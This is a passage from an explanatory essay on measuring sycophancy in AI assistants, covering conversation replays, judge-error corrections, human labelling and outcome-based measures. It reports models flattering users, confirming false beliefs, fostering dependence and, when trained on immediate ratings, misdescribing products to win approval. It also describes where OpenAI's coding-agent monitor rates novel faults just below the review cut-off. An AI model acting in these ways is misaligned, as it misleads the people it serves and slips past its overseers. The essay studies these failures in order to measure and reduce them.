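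The search for unlisted faults might also catch an unexpected form of flattery. OpenAI's audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if the company had been running it then, but that is only one success, and the fault was fairly common. The registered claim about new faults in GPT-5.4 covered only those occurring in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and would be very unlikely to appear fewer than 10 times. OpenAI assumed that its audit would notice any fault that appeared at least 10 times.

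In OpenAI's experiments, the detection limit for faults already on the list was about 1 in 200,000 messages. Some of the worst results of over-agreeableness could be rarer. Suppose a model encourages someone to stop taking essential medication once in a million replies. A replay of 200,000 messages would have an 82% chance of containing no such case, but an assistant that writes a billion replies a day would give that encouragement 1,000 times a day.

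Auditors can improve their chances of finding a fault by replaying more of the conversations in which it is likely, such as those about medication. They then adjust for the oversampling when they calculate the overall rate. The researchers suggest this method for future versions. It requires knowing which conversations are risky, so tests built from hard prompts are still necessary.

### Why one reply may not be enough

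OpenAI simulates only the next reply, but flattery can build up over a conversation. In the lunch business example, the old model might have already pointed out that the plan loses money, which would make it easy for the candidate model to be honest. After release, the candidate will write the earlier replies too, and may already have called the plan brilliant.

Suppose that a candidate flatters in 4% of replies when the previous reply was candid, but in 60% when the previous reply was flattering. If the old model flattered in 2% of its replies, the replay will show a rate of

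$$0.98\times4\%+0.02\times60\%\approx5.1\%$$

In long live conversations, the candidate follows its own replies instead. Its rate $f$ settles where

$$f=0.04(1-f)+0.60f$$

which gives about 9.1%. The judge labelled every reply correctly, but the forecast is little more than half the true rate.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. The errors left after removing fidelity problems were modest, which also suggests that the older model's replies didn't badly distort most of the 20 forecasts. But sycophancy wasn't among the faults forecast, and it is more likely than most to grow during a conversation, because each compliment makes the next honest criticism more awkward.

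A team could test this by having a simulated user continue some of the real conversations for another ten turns. The later turns would be less realistic, but a rise in flattery from the first new reply to the tenth would show that the single-reply estimate was too low. Once an A/B test has begun, the team can also replay the candidate on the conversations it has had with users and compare the result with the original forecast. For models with memory, a replay that omits the user's earlier chats would also miss any flattery those chats encourage.

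### Audits by outsiders

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's private conversations. OpenAI tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of fault rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. With an error of 2.44, a fault with a true rate of 20 per 100,000 might appear to have a rate of 8 or 49. The WildChat estimates also correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for warning of problems but poor for checking whether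 a company has kept within a narrow limit.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat would therefore be a weak guide to flattery that builds up over time. People who knew that their chats would become public may also have avoided the personal subjects on which flattery does most harm. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely linked to agents and tools.

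Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, because companies seldom publish it. That reasoning can help a judge decide whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding it raised the average error on misalignment faults from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. A sycophancy audit should lose less without the reasoning than a deception audit, because flattery appears in the reply itself.

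Public data also allows comparisons between companies, which can't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's simulated-user tool, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

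Some outsiders are now getting direct access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce expects to publish its findings.

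## How do human labels correct an automatic judge?

Nobody can read 100,000 replayed replies before a release, so an automatic judge labels them. Its mistakes can hide a real change in the model or make it look as if the model changed when it didn't. If people label a sample of the same replies, a company can estimate the judge's errors and adjust the result. The arithmetic is simple, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the sample is chosen and how accurately people label it.

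### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Sensitivity and specificity measure the errors of a judge that answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of flattering replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it does not flag. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 misses 20% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones.

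Let $\theta$ be the true rate of flattery, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The flagged replies consist of the flattery that the judge catches plus its false alarms, so the flagged rate is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

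If the judge flags 9% of replies, the true rate of flattering replies is 0.04 / 0.75, or about 5.3%. In 10,000 replies, 533 are flattering and the judge catches 427 of them. It also flags 473 of the 9,467 acceptable replies, so more than half of its 900 flags are false alarms.

Lee and colleagues show that the flagged rate overstates rare behaviour and understates common behaviour. For this judge, it switches from too high to too low at a true rate of 20%, where misses and false alarms cancel out.

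For very rare faults, specificity matters most. OpenAI's judge flagged GPT-5.4 for encouraging emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000 live replies. A judge with 99.9% specificity would flag about 100 in 100,000 even if the model never did this.

Real sycophancy judges can be much less specific than the one in the example. *PersistBench* (2026) reports a check of its judge on 50 replies that people had labelled. The judge caught 80.7% of the failures, and 83.3% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable replies, a specificity of 74%. Failures made up 62% of that sample. If only 5% of replies were sycophantic, the same judge would flag 29% of all replies, and only about one flag in seven would be correct.

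### When training changes the judge's errors

Now suppose the company trains the model further on user approval, and the model learns a kind of flattery that the judge tends to miss. For example, the model no longer calls the lunch business brilliant, but it leaves out the calculation showing that the plan loses money. The judge's sensitivity falls to 0.40 while its specificity stays the same.

| | Before training | After training |
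|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Flagged rate | 9% | 8% |
| Rate corrected with the original labels | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| True rate | 5.3% | 8.6% |

A team that reused its original estimate of the judge's errors would report that flattery had fallen by a quarter when it had risen by about 60%. Keeping the judge out of training makes this less likely, but a model can still learn subtler flattery from users, who may miss it too.

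Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the true rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. They consider this assumption reasonable when the judge and its instructions stay the same. However, Fiedler (2026) used exam questions with known answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and found that a judge can be much better at grading one model than another.

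Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so it excluded the true difference.

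The cause was the correction's denominator, $q_1+q_0-1$, known as Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any calibration error.

Testing whether the judge is equally good on both models doesn't fully solve the problem. In mathematics, the difference in $J$ was not statistically significant and the models were almost exactly equal in accuracy, but applying the same judge error rates to both still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. People therefore need to label a fresh sample of replies from every candidate model, and from each checkpoint when engineers use a judge to plot quality against the proxy score.

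### Using a fresh sample

Once a company has fresh labels, it can correct the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists with many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. The judge labels $N$ replies, and people label a separate random sample of $n$ replies that the judge has also labelled. If $\hat Y$ is the judge's label and $Y$ the human one, with 1 meaning flattery, the estimate is

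$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-\hat Y_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the average difference between people's labels and the judge's. Suppose that after training, the judge flags 8% of 100,000 replies for flattery. People read 1,000 other replies and find flattery in 86, while the judge flags 80 of the same 1,000. Adding the difference of 0.6 percentage points to 8% gives an estimate of 8.6%.

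The formula is right on average, however bad the judge is, but every disagreement between the judge and a labeller adds noise, so the result can be noisier than if the judge were ignored. As a rule of thumb, the basic method helps only when disagreements are rarer than the behaviour itself. Here, the judge and labeller disagree on 5.8% of replies before training and 9.7% after, and both figures are higher than the true rate of flattery.

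Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\left(\hat p_N-\hat p_n\right)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the rate that people found in their sample, and $\hat p_N$ and $\hat p_n$ are the judge's flagged rates in the large set and in that sample. If the judge flags 9% of the large set but 10% of the sample, the sample probably contains slightly too much flattery, and the formula lowers the human figure a little. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. When the judge has labelled a very large number of replies, the best weight is

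$$\lambda^*=\frac{\theta(q_1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

This comes to 0.46 before training and 0.37 after it. In practice, the team estimates the weight from its labelled sample. Compared with using human labels alone, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. That is about 35% before training and 13% after it.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. For 1,000 human labels, they imply the following margins of error, in percentage points:

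| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With the tuned method, 1,000 labels for each model would be enough to show that flattery had risen. The saving in human labels is modest, though, and it shrinks as the judge becomes less reliable. A 35% cut in variance means that 650 labels give the same precision as 1,000 would without the judge, and a 13% cut means that 870 do.

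Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Rogan–Gladen correction. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Labeling 1,000 replies at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which a large company can easily manage. The company could estimate the rate of common flattery from those labels and use the judge mainly to find examples and search for rare faults.

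Fiedler also recommends the tuned method, with separate labels for each model, but it doesn't fully correct for a bad judge. On the biology questions it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval that excluded the true figure. Readers could spot such cases if researchers followed Fiedler's reporting checklist and stated whether a result is raw or corrected, whether the models share calibration labels, and what the judge's sensitivity and specificity are, with confidence intervals.

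### Which replies should people read?

Reading only the replies a judge flagged reveals its false alarms but not its misses. In the worked example, the number of flattering replies the judge missed in 10,000 rose from 107 before training to 514 after it. Reviewers who read every flagged reply would see none of these misses. They would confirm 427 cases of flattery before training and 343 after it, and the share of flags that were correct would fall only from 47% to 43%. They would conclude that flattery had fallen by a fifth and that the judge was working much as before.

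Reading flagged responses is still useful when a score looks wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. Staff investigated and traced the apparent decline to a grading error involving requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. OpenAI's policies permit such translations.

A team that investigates only disappointing scores will fix the errors that lower its model's scores but miss those that raise them, so it should inspect surprising improvements just as closely.

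An automatic judge can also raise more false alarms for one model than for another. In replays of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. If the process deletes a name, a model that fills in a plausible one may seem to have invented it. OpenAI had not confirmed this explanation when it published the card. A fresh human-labelled sample from each model would help test it, as long as the labellers could tell which details were missing.

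To find misses, people must also read replies that the judge passed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, did this with AI tutors. Simulated students stated a misconception and then pressed the tutor to agree, for example by saying it was in their notes. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each acted as tutor, and both judged all the replies. The researchers read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and found 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked a random sample of replies on which the judges agreed, and changed 10 of the 98 usable ones from a pass to sycophantic.

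Those 10 cases raise the estimated sycophancy rate considerably, because the judges had passed nearly 3,900 replies between them. The reported rate was 14.1%. If the sample is representative, the true rate was about 23%, though with so few labels it could plausibly have been from 19% to 29%.

Using two judges helped, mainly because one of them, GPT-5.2, missed nearly all the sycophancy. It flagged none of the 322 sycophantic replies that it had written as tutor. Leniency towards itself does not fully explain this, since it also missed 200 of Claude's 210. Sonnet 4.5 missed only 4 of its own. If GPT-5.2 had been the only judge, its own measured sycophancy rate would have been 0.0%. No formula can correct for a judge that flags nothing. The Rogan–Gladen denominator is then zero, and the tuned method falls back on the human labels.

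A judge can also be good at finding clear cases but poor at finding doubtful ones. OpenAI tested a monitor that rates misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of trials. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in 69%. Its recall (sensitivity) across both sets was about 76%. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each clear transcript, but the repeats mostly show how consistent it is and don't make the 21 examples more varied.

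The cut-off matters because people at OpenAI mainly review transcripts that the monitor rates 3 or 4. To simulate unanticipated faults, the company removed each known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Most serious faults of a new kind would therefore be rated just below the level that people usually review. OpenAI says it is developing extra stages to escalate unusual lower-rated cases.

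A good sample includes both flagged and unflagged replies, drawn at random within each group and weighted by the group's share of traffic. For the judge before training, the best split is about 310 flagged and 690 unflagged replies, which cuts the margin of error from 1.1 points to 0.9. The unflagged group needs more labels because it contains 91% of the traffic, so a small error in its rate has a large effect on the total.

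Rare faults are still hard to detect. If people read 3,000 unflagged replies and find no problem, the judge could still be missing a fault that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 such replies. OpenAI's judge found that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance at about a third of that rate. Auditors can catch more of these faults by sampling more of the replies where misses are likely, such as those on which two judges disagree or those that a monitor rates just below the cut-off.

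### When labellers disagree

All these corrections depend on the human label being correct, but people often disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three annotators labelled 300 replies and agreed with one another 75.2% of the time on average.

Comparing a judge with the majority vote of several annotators can make the judge look more reliable than a person, because the vote cancels some individual mistakes and is easier to match than any one annotator. In the same study, the judge matched the annotators' majority 81.5% of the time.

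Measured agreement also depends on which replies the check includes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.93 against the labels of four annotators when the annotators were unanimous, but 0.70 against their majority label. A company that discards disputed replies will overrate its judge, much as testing only on clear transcripts would have made OpenAI's monitor look better than it was.

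Simple questions produce better labels. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), the judge agreed closely with each annotator on whether an answer was sycophantic, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.93, but kappas were only 0.28 to 0.48 on how the model's reasoning had drifted. The annotators in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) agreed more often on whether a reply had become worse than on whether the user had given a cue that invited agreement. That pilot covered only 48 conversations, but its results suggest asking labellers whether the reply became worse rather than what the user intended.

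Labellers will sometimes disagree even with the best instructions, because a reply can reasonably count as either tactful or evasive. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that forcing labellers to choose a single answer hides this disagreement. They suggest letting labellers mark every answer they consider reasonable. In an experiment on toxic comments, the usual selection method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the best choice under their method. If labellers can mark several answers, a company could report that 5% of replies are clearly flattering and another 4% arguably so. If an update moves replies from the first group to the second, a single rate might miss or exaggerate the change.

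### Labellers who like flattery

A more serious problem arises when labellers agree because they all fall for the same flattery. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that politely giving in can look very much like good teaching. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this shared error. If labellers miss 30% of the flattery in the model after training, and raise no false alarms, a perfectly executed correction will report a flattery rate of 6.0% when the true rate is 8.6%.

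Some evidence suggests that people like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make economic decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a more sycophantic version of the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. But the standard version was already sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The researchers suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation users like best. Labellers with the same tastes would still approve ordinary flattery, even though they would reject excessive praise.

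Labellers have one advantage over users, since the compliment isn't addressed to them, but they also need the facts. A labeller who knows that the lunch business must sell 112 meals a day to break even can check whether the reply mentions it, while one asked only whether the reply is "good" may reward its warmth.

A company can also test its labellers by secretly adding replies with known faults to the ones they label. If they catch only 70% of the planted flattery, the corrected flattery rate is probably too low. Planted faults tend to be more obvious than real ones, so the labellers may catch an even smaller share of the real ones.

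### Limits on reading private chats

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a random sample, but a company can't let staff read just any conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes one compromise. Claude classified a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations, while people checked its labels only on conversations that users had chosen to share, such as by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Three raters first labelled 11 conversations and discussed their differences, then labelled 100 independently. Their agreement with Claude ranged from 84.3% on the type of conversation to 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted Claude to produce content.

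Agreement on whether Claude had pushed back against the user was 89.8%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often Claude pushed back. If it did so in a tenth of the conversations, a judge that always answered "no" would reach 90% agreement.

Anthropic used this check only to validate its categories. Using it to correct a rate would need more care, since people often share a chat because something went wrong. Suppose that 20% of shared replies are flattering, compared with 5.3% of all replies. The judge from the worked example would also flag 20% of the shared replies, because its misses and false alarms would cancel out. The average difference between the human labels and the judge's labels would then be zero, so the basic method would leave the flagged rate for all traffic at 9%.

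The Rogan–Gladen correction does better here. It would recover the true 5.3%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in shared and unshared chats. That assumption fails if people share chats with obvious flattery and never notice the subtle kind.

A better approach is to ask a random sample of users for permission to read their chats before they know how the conversation will go. Some will refuse, and they may be the ones who discuss the most personal subjects. Where its privacy rules allow, the company can run the judge on everyone's chats without a person reading them, then compare how often it flags chats from users who agreed and users who refused. A large gap would show that the volunteers are unrepresentative. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that they are representative, because the judge might be missing more flattery in the chats that nobody can read.

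## What can be measured after the moment of approval has passed?

Accurate labels describe what a model wrote, not what happened to the person who read it. To learn how things turned out, a company can look for clues in later messages, ask the user, or try to predict the outcome.

### Ratings before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for three ways a conversation could undermine the user's judgement. In reality distortion, Claude confirms a false belief, for example that the neighbours are spying on the user. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude settle a moral question, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In action distortion, the user hands over a personal decision, for example by sending a break-up message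 exactly as Claude wrote it.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations in which these problems were very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. These ratings measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who had sent the message and now wrote "it wasn't me".

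Severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind. These rates are rough. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a person's, but on a four-level scale, a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case that wasn't severe. False alarms could also account for much of a rate as low as 1 in 6,000.

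To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 others that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations in general, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. The share was well below average when the user seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

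Anthropic concludes that people tend to like these exchanges at the time but rate them poorly once they have acted on them. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks, because the classifier uses regret as one sign of a harmful action. Someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result would probably not be counted. People who express regret unsurprisingly give low ratings, and the figures don't measure how often acting on Claude's advice leads to regret.

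Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Someone who ends a friendship because Claude wrongly confirmed their suspicion of a plot may be just as grateful a month later. A delayed rating therefore improves on an immediate one only if the user has since learned that the advice was bad.

The higher ratings also don't prove that users prefer replies of this kind. People choose whether to rate, and Anthropic notes that very good and very bad exchanges are probably over-represented among those they rate. Users who seek validation may also give generous ratings whatever reply they get. The pattern held within each subject area, so the higher ratings don't come only from relationship chats being rated better than coding chats. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

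Self-selection also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, perhaps partly because Claude made fewer basic mistakes. If users have fewer wrong answers to complain about, other kinds of conversation will make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common.

### Does a preference model discourage these replies?

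Companies rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices between replies. Opus wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, for example by having the user ask to be told what to do. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers from a model they had instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus marked which were disempowering.

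Next, the researchers used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best reply from larger and larger groups. If the model discouraged disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies should have fallen as the groups grew, but it barely changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always avoided disempowering replies and another that always picked them.

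So this preference model didn't have the bias that raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have given it, but it offered no protection either. Selecting from 32 replies is also a much weaker form of optimization than a full run of reinforcement learning, which could magnify a preference too slight to see here. The grader sometimes gave different marks to replies with no apparent difference, which would make any real preference look smaller.

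### What flattering advice does to people

An experiment can separate the effect of a reply from the character of the person who asked for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the person asking in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum described earlier. Voters had blamed that person in all four. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

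The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale. The first column covers one of the experiments with imagined quarrels.

| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
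| Intention to use the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Making the tone warm or machine-like, or telling participants that a person had written the advice, made no detectable difference to how far it swayed them. This suggests that a company can't solve the problem by making its assistant sound less friendly.

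The effects were smaller for participants' own quarrels, and harder to interpret because nobody else had judged who was to blame. Some of the people who became more confident may have been right. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for fairly minor and ambiguous disputes, partly to spare participants distress. More serious quarrels could produce larger effects, or smaller ones if people have already made up their minds.

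The comparison was also between endorsement and disapproval, with no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as support. Part of each gap may therefore exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because flattery made them less willing. The choice of comparison may also explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were less keen on extra flattery, since their alternative was an already agreeable chatbot rather than a critical one.

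People gave all these answers straight after receiving the advice. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and nobody checked a month later whether those people had apologised or the friendship had survived.

### What to ask, and when

The obvious method is to survey users after they have had time to act. A day is long enough for a recipe, but the lunch business needs several months. Questions about events are better than questions about satisfaction, because a misled user may still be grateful. Goodwill is less likely to affect the answers to "Did you resign?" and "Do your sales cover your costs?" than the answer to "Was this helpful?" The company must link each answer to the original conversation, so it needs the user's consent in advance.

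One founder's success or failure reveals little about the quality of the advice, because luck also affects the outcome. If the company assigns users to two models at random and surveys both groups, luck should affect the groups about equally. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found lasting benefits to well-being.

People can show regret in their behaviour as well as in their answers, by returning the television, cancelling the subscription or undoing the edit. A reversal takes some effort, so it is more convincing evidence than a rating, but many decisions can't be reversed, and chat logs miss most reversals. Sharma and colleagues found signs of a regretted or inauthentic action in only 0.018% of conversations. They regard this as a minimum because people rarely come back to tell Claude that its advice went badly.

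Surveys and reversals both depend on the user discovering that something went wrong. A company can avoid this by measuring whether the task succeeded, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests or a television has the resolution the buyer needed. Some users would have succeeded without help, so a high success rate means little until the company compares it with another model's. Much personal advice has no agreed measure of success. A couple staying together, for example, doesn't show whether the advice they received was good.

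A company could also measure whether people can still manage without the assistant, by asking some users to write a cover letter unaided or to fill in a questionnaire about how distressed they would feel if they lost access. But relying on a tool is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not worse off in any way that matters. Independence is a better goal for a student learning algebra, or for someone who asks an assistant before every decision, than for an accountant who no longer adds up columns by hand.

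### Why coming back is not the same as benefiting

Retention, the share of users who return after a given time, is much easier to measure than any of these. Companies already record it without surveys, and it extends well past the moment of approval. It reportedly counted in favour of HH, the ChatGPT version that OpenAI had to withdraw. Meta chose "Love" reactions as a training signal partly because they were linked to retention.

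Retention is an unreliable measure of whether a model has helped people. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants were more inclined to return to the model that had made them less willing to apologise. Someone who has learned to write their own cover letters will visit less often, which counts as a loss against a retention target.

Short-term activity can even mislead a company about its own long-term retention. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts on online experiments. Most of them thought effects rarely change direction over time, but content quality was one of the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Flattery, like clickbait,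 appeals immediately and does its harm later, so a retention figure from a week-long A/B test is especially suspect for flattery. A two-year figure would be better, but users who stayed because of an unhealthy attachment would still be counted as a success.

The best-known evidence on heavy use comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They asked participants to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28.

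At the end of the study, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and each person's starting score on the same measure. If a company had rewarded its model for time spent, the model would have received the most reward for its conversations with these people.

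But this doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because they had become lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this effect. The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

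The random assignment is of limited help. People with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the voice itself made people talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people with equal times can mislead. A text user who talks for ten minutes a day may be unusually keen on chatbots, while a voice user who does so may be fairly typical. The best test of the effects of heavy use would randomly give some people a daily time limit, then compare everyone given a limit, even if some exceeded it, with everyone who wasn't.

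This uncertainty does not make retention a safer target. A company needs evidence that people who return more are better off before it treats return visits as a benefit, and the best available study suggests the opposite. A fall in retention is still a useful warning, since users may be leaving because the model has become worse.

### Simulating hindsight

Waiting months for an outcome is impractical when a training run needs thousands of judgements. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation instead. After the user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the simulated result before judging the conversation.

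A customer might need an 8K television but be unable to see the specifications. A rating given straight after the chat depends on what the customer expects, so the assistant can raise it by claiming that a 4K set is 8K. If the customer instead gives the rating after the television arrives and turns out to be 4K, the rating drops. When a model simulates this outcome, it must make its prediction without access to the conversation, so that the assistant can't improve the result by exaggerating.

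In the training experiments, language models played the customers and raters. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of customers' decisions, the same overoptimisation as in the lunch example. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama 3, one trained on immediate ratings and one on ratings with simulated hindsight. Participants rated the chat, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chat again. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

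| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision is −1 if the item doesn't meet the requirement and 0 if the person buys nothing. If the item is suitable, the value is the lowest price among suitable items divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

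An A/B test that recorded only the first row would have shown no clear difference between the two models, since the gap of 0.05 is far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.28. For the model trained on immediate ratings, what people thought of a chat did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen, but for the other model it did. This suggests that better training could make ordinary ratings more trustworthy too.

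Shopping is an easy case, though. The simulation only has to check whether a television has the right resolution, and participants learned the result within the same session, without spending their own money. To judge the lunch plan, a simulation would have to predict local demand, rent, competitors and how the founder copes with a bad month. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may be inadequate for outcomes that unfold in stages.

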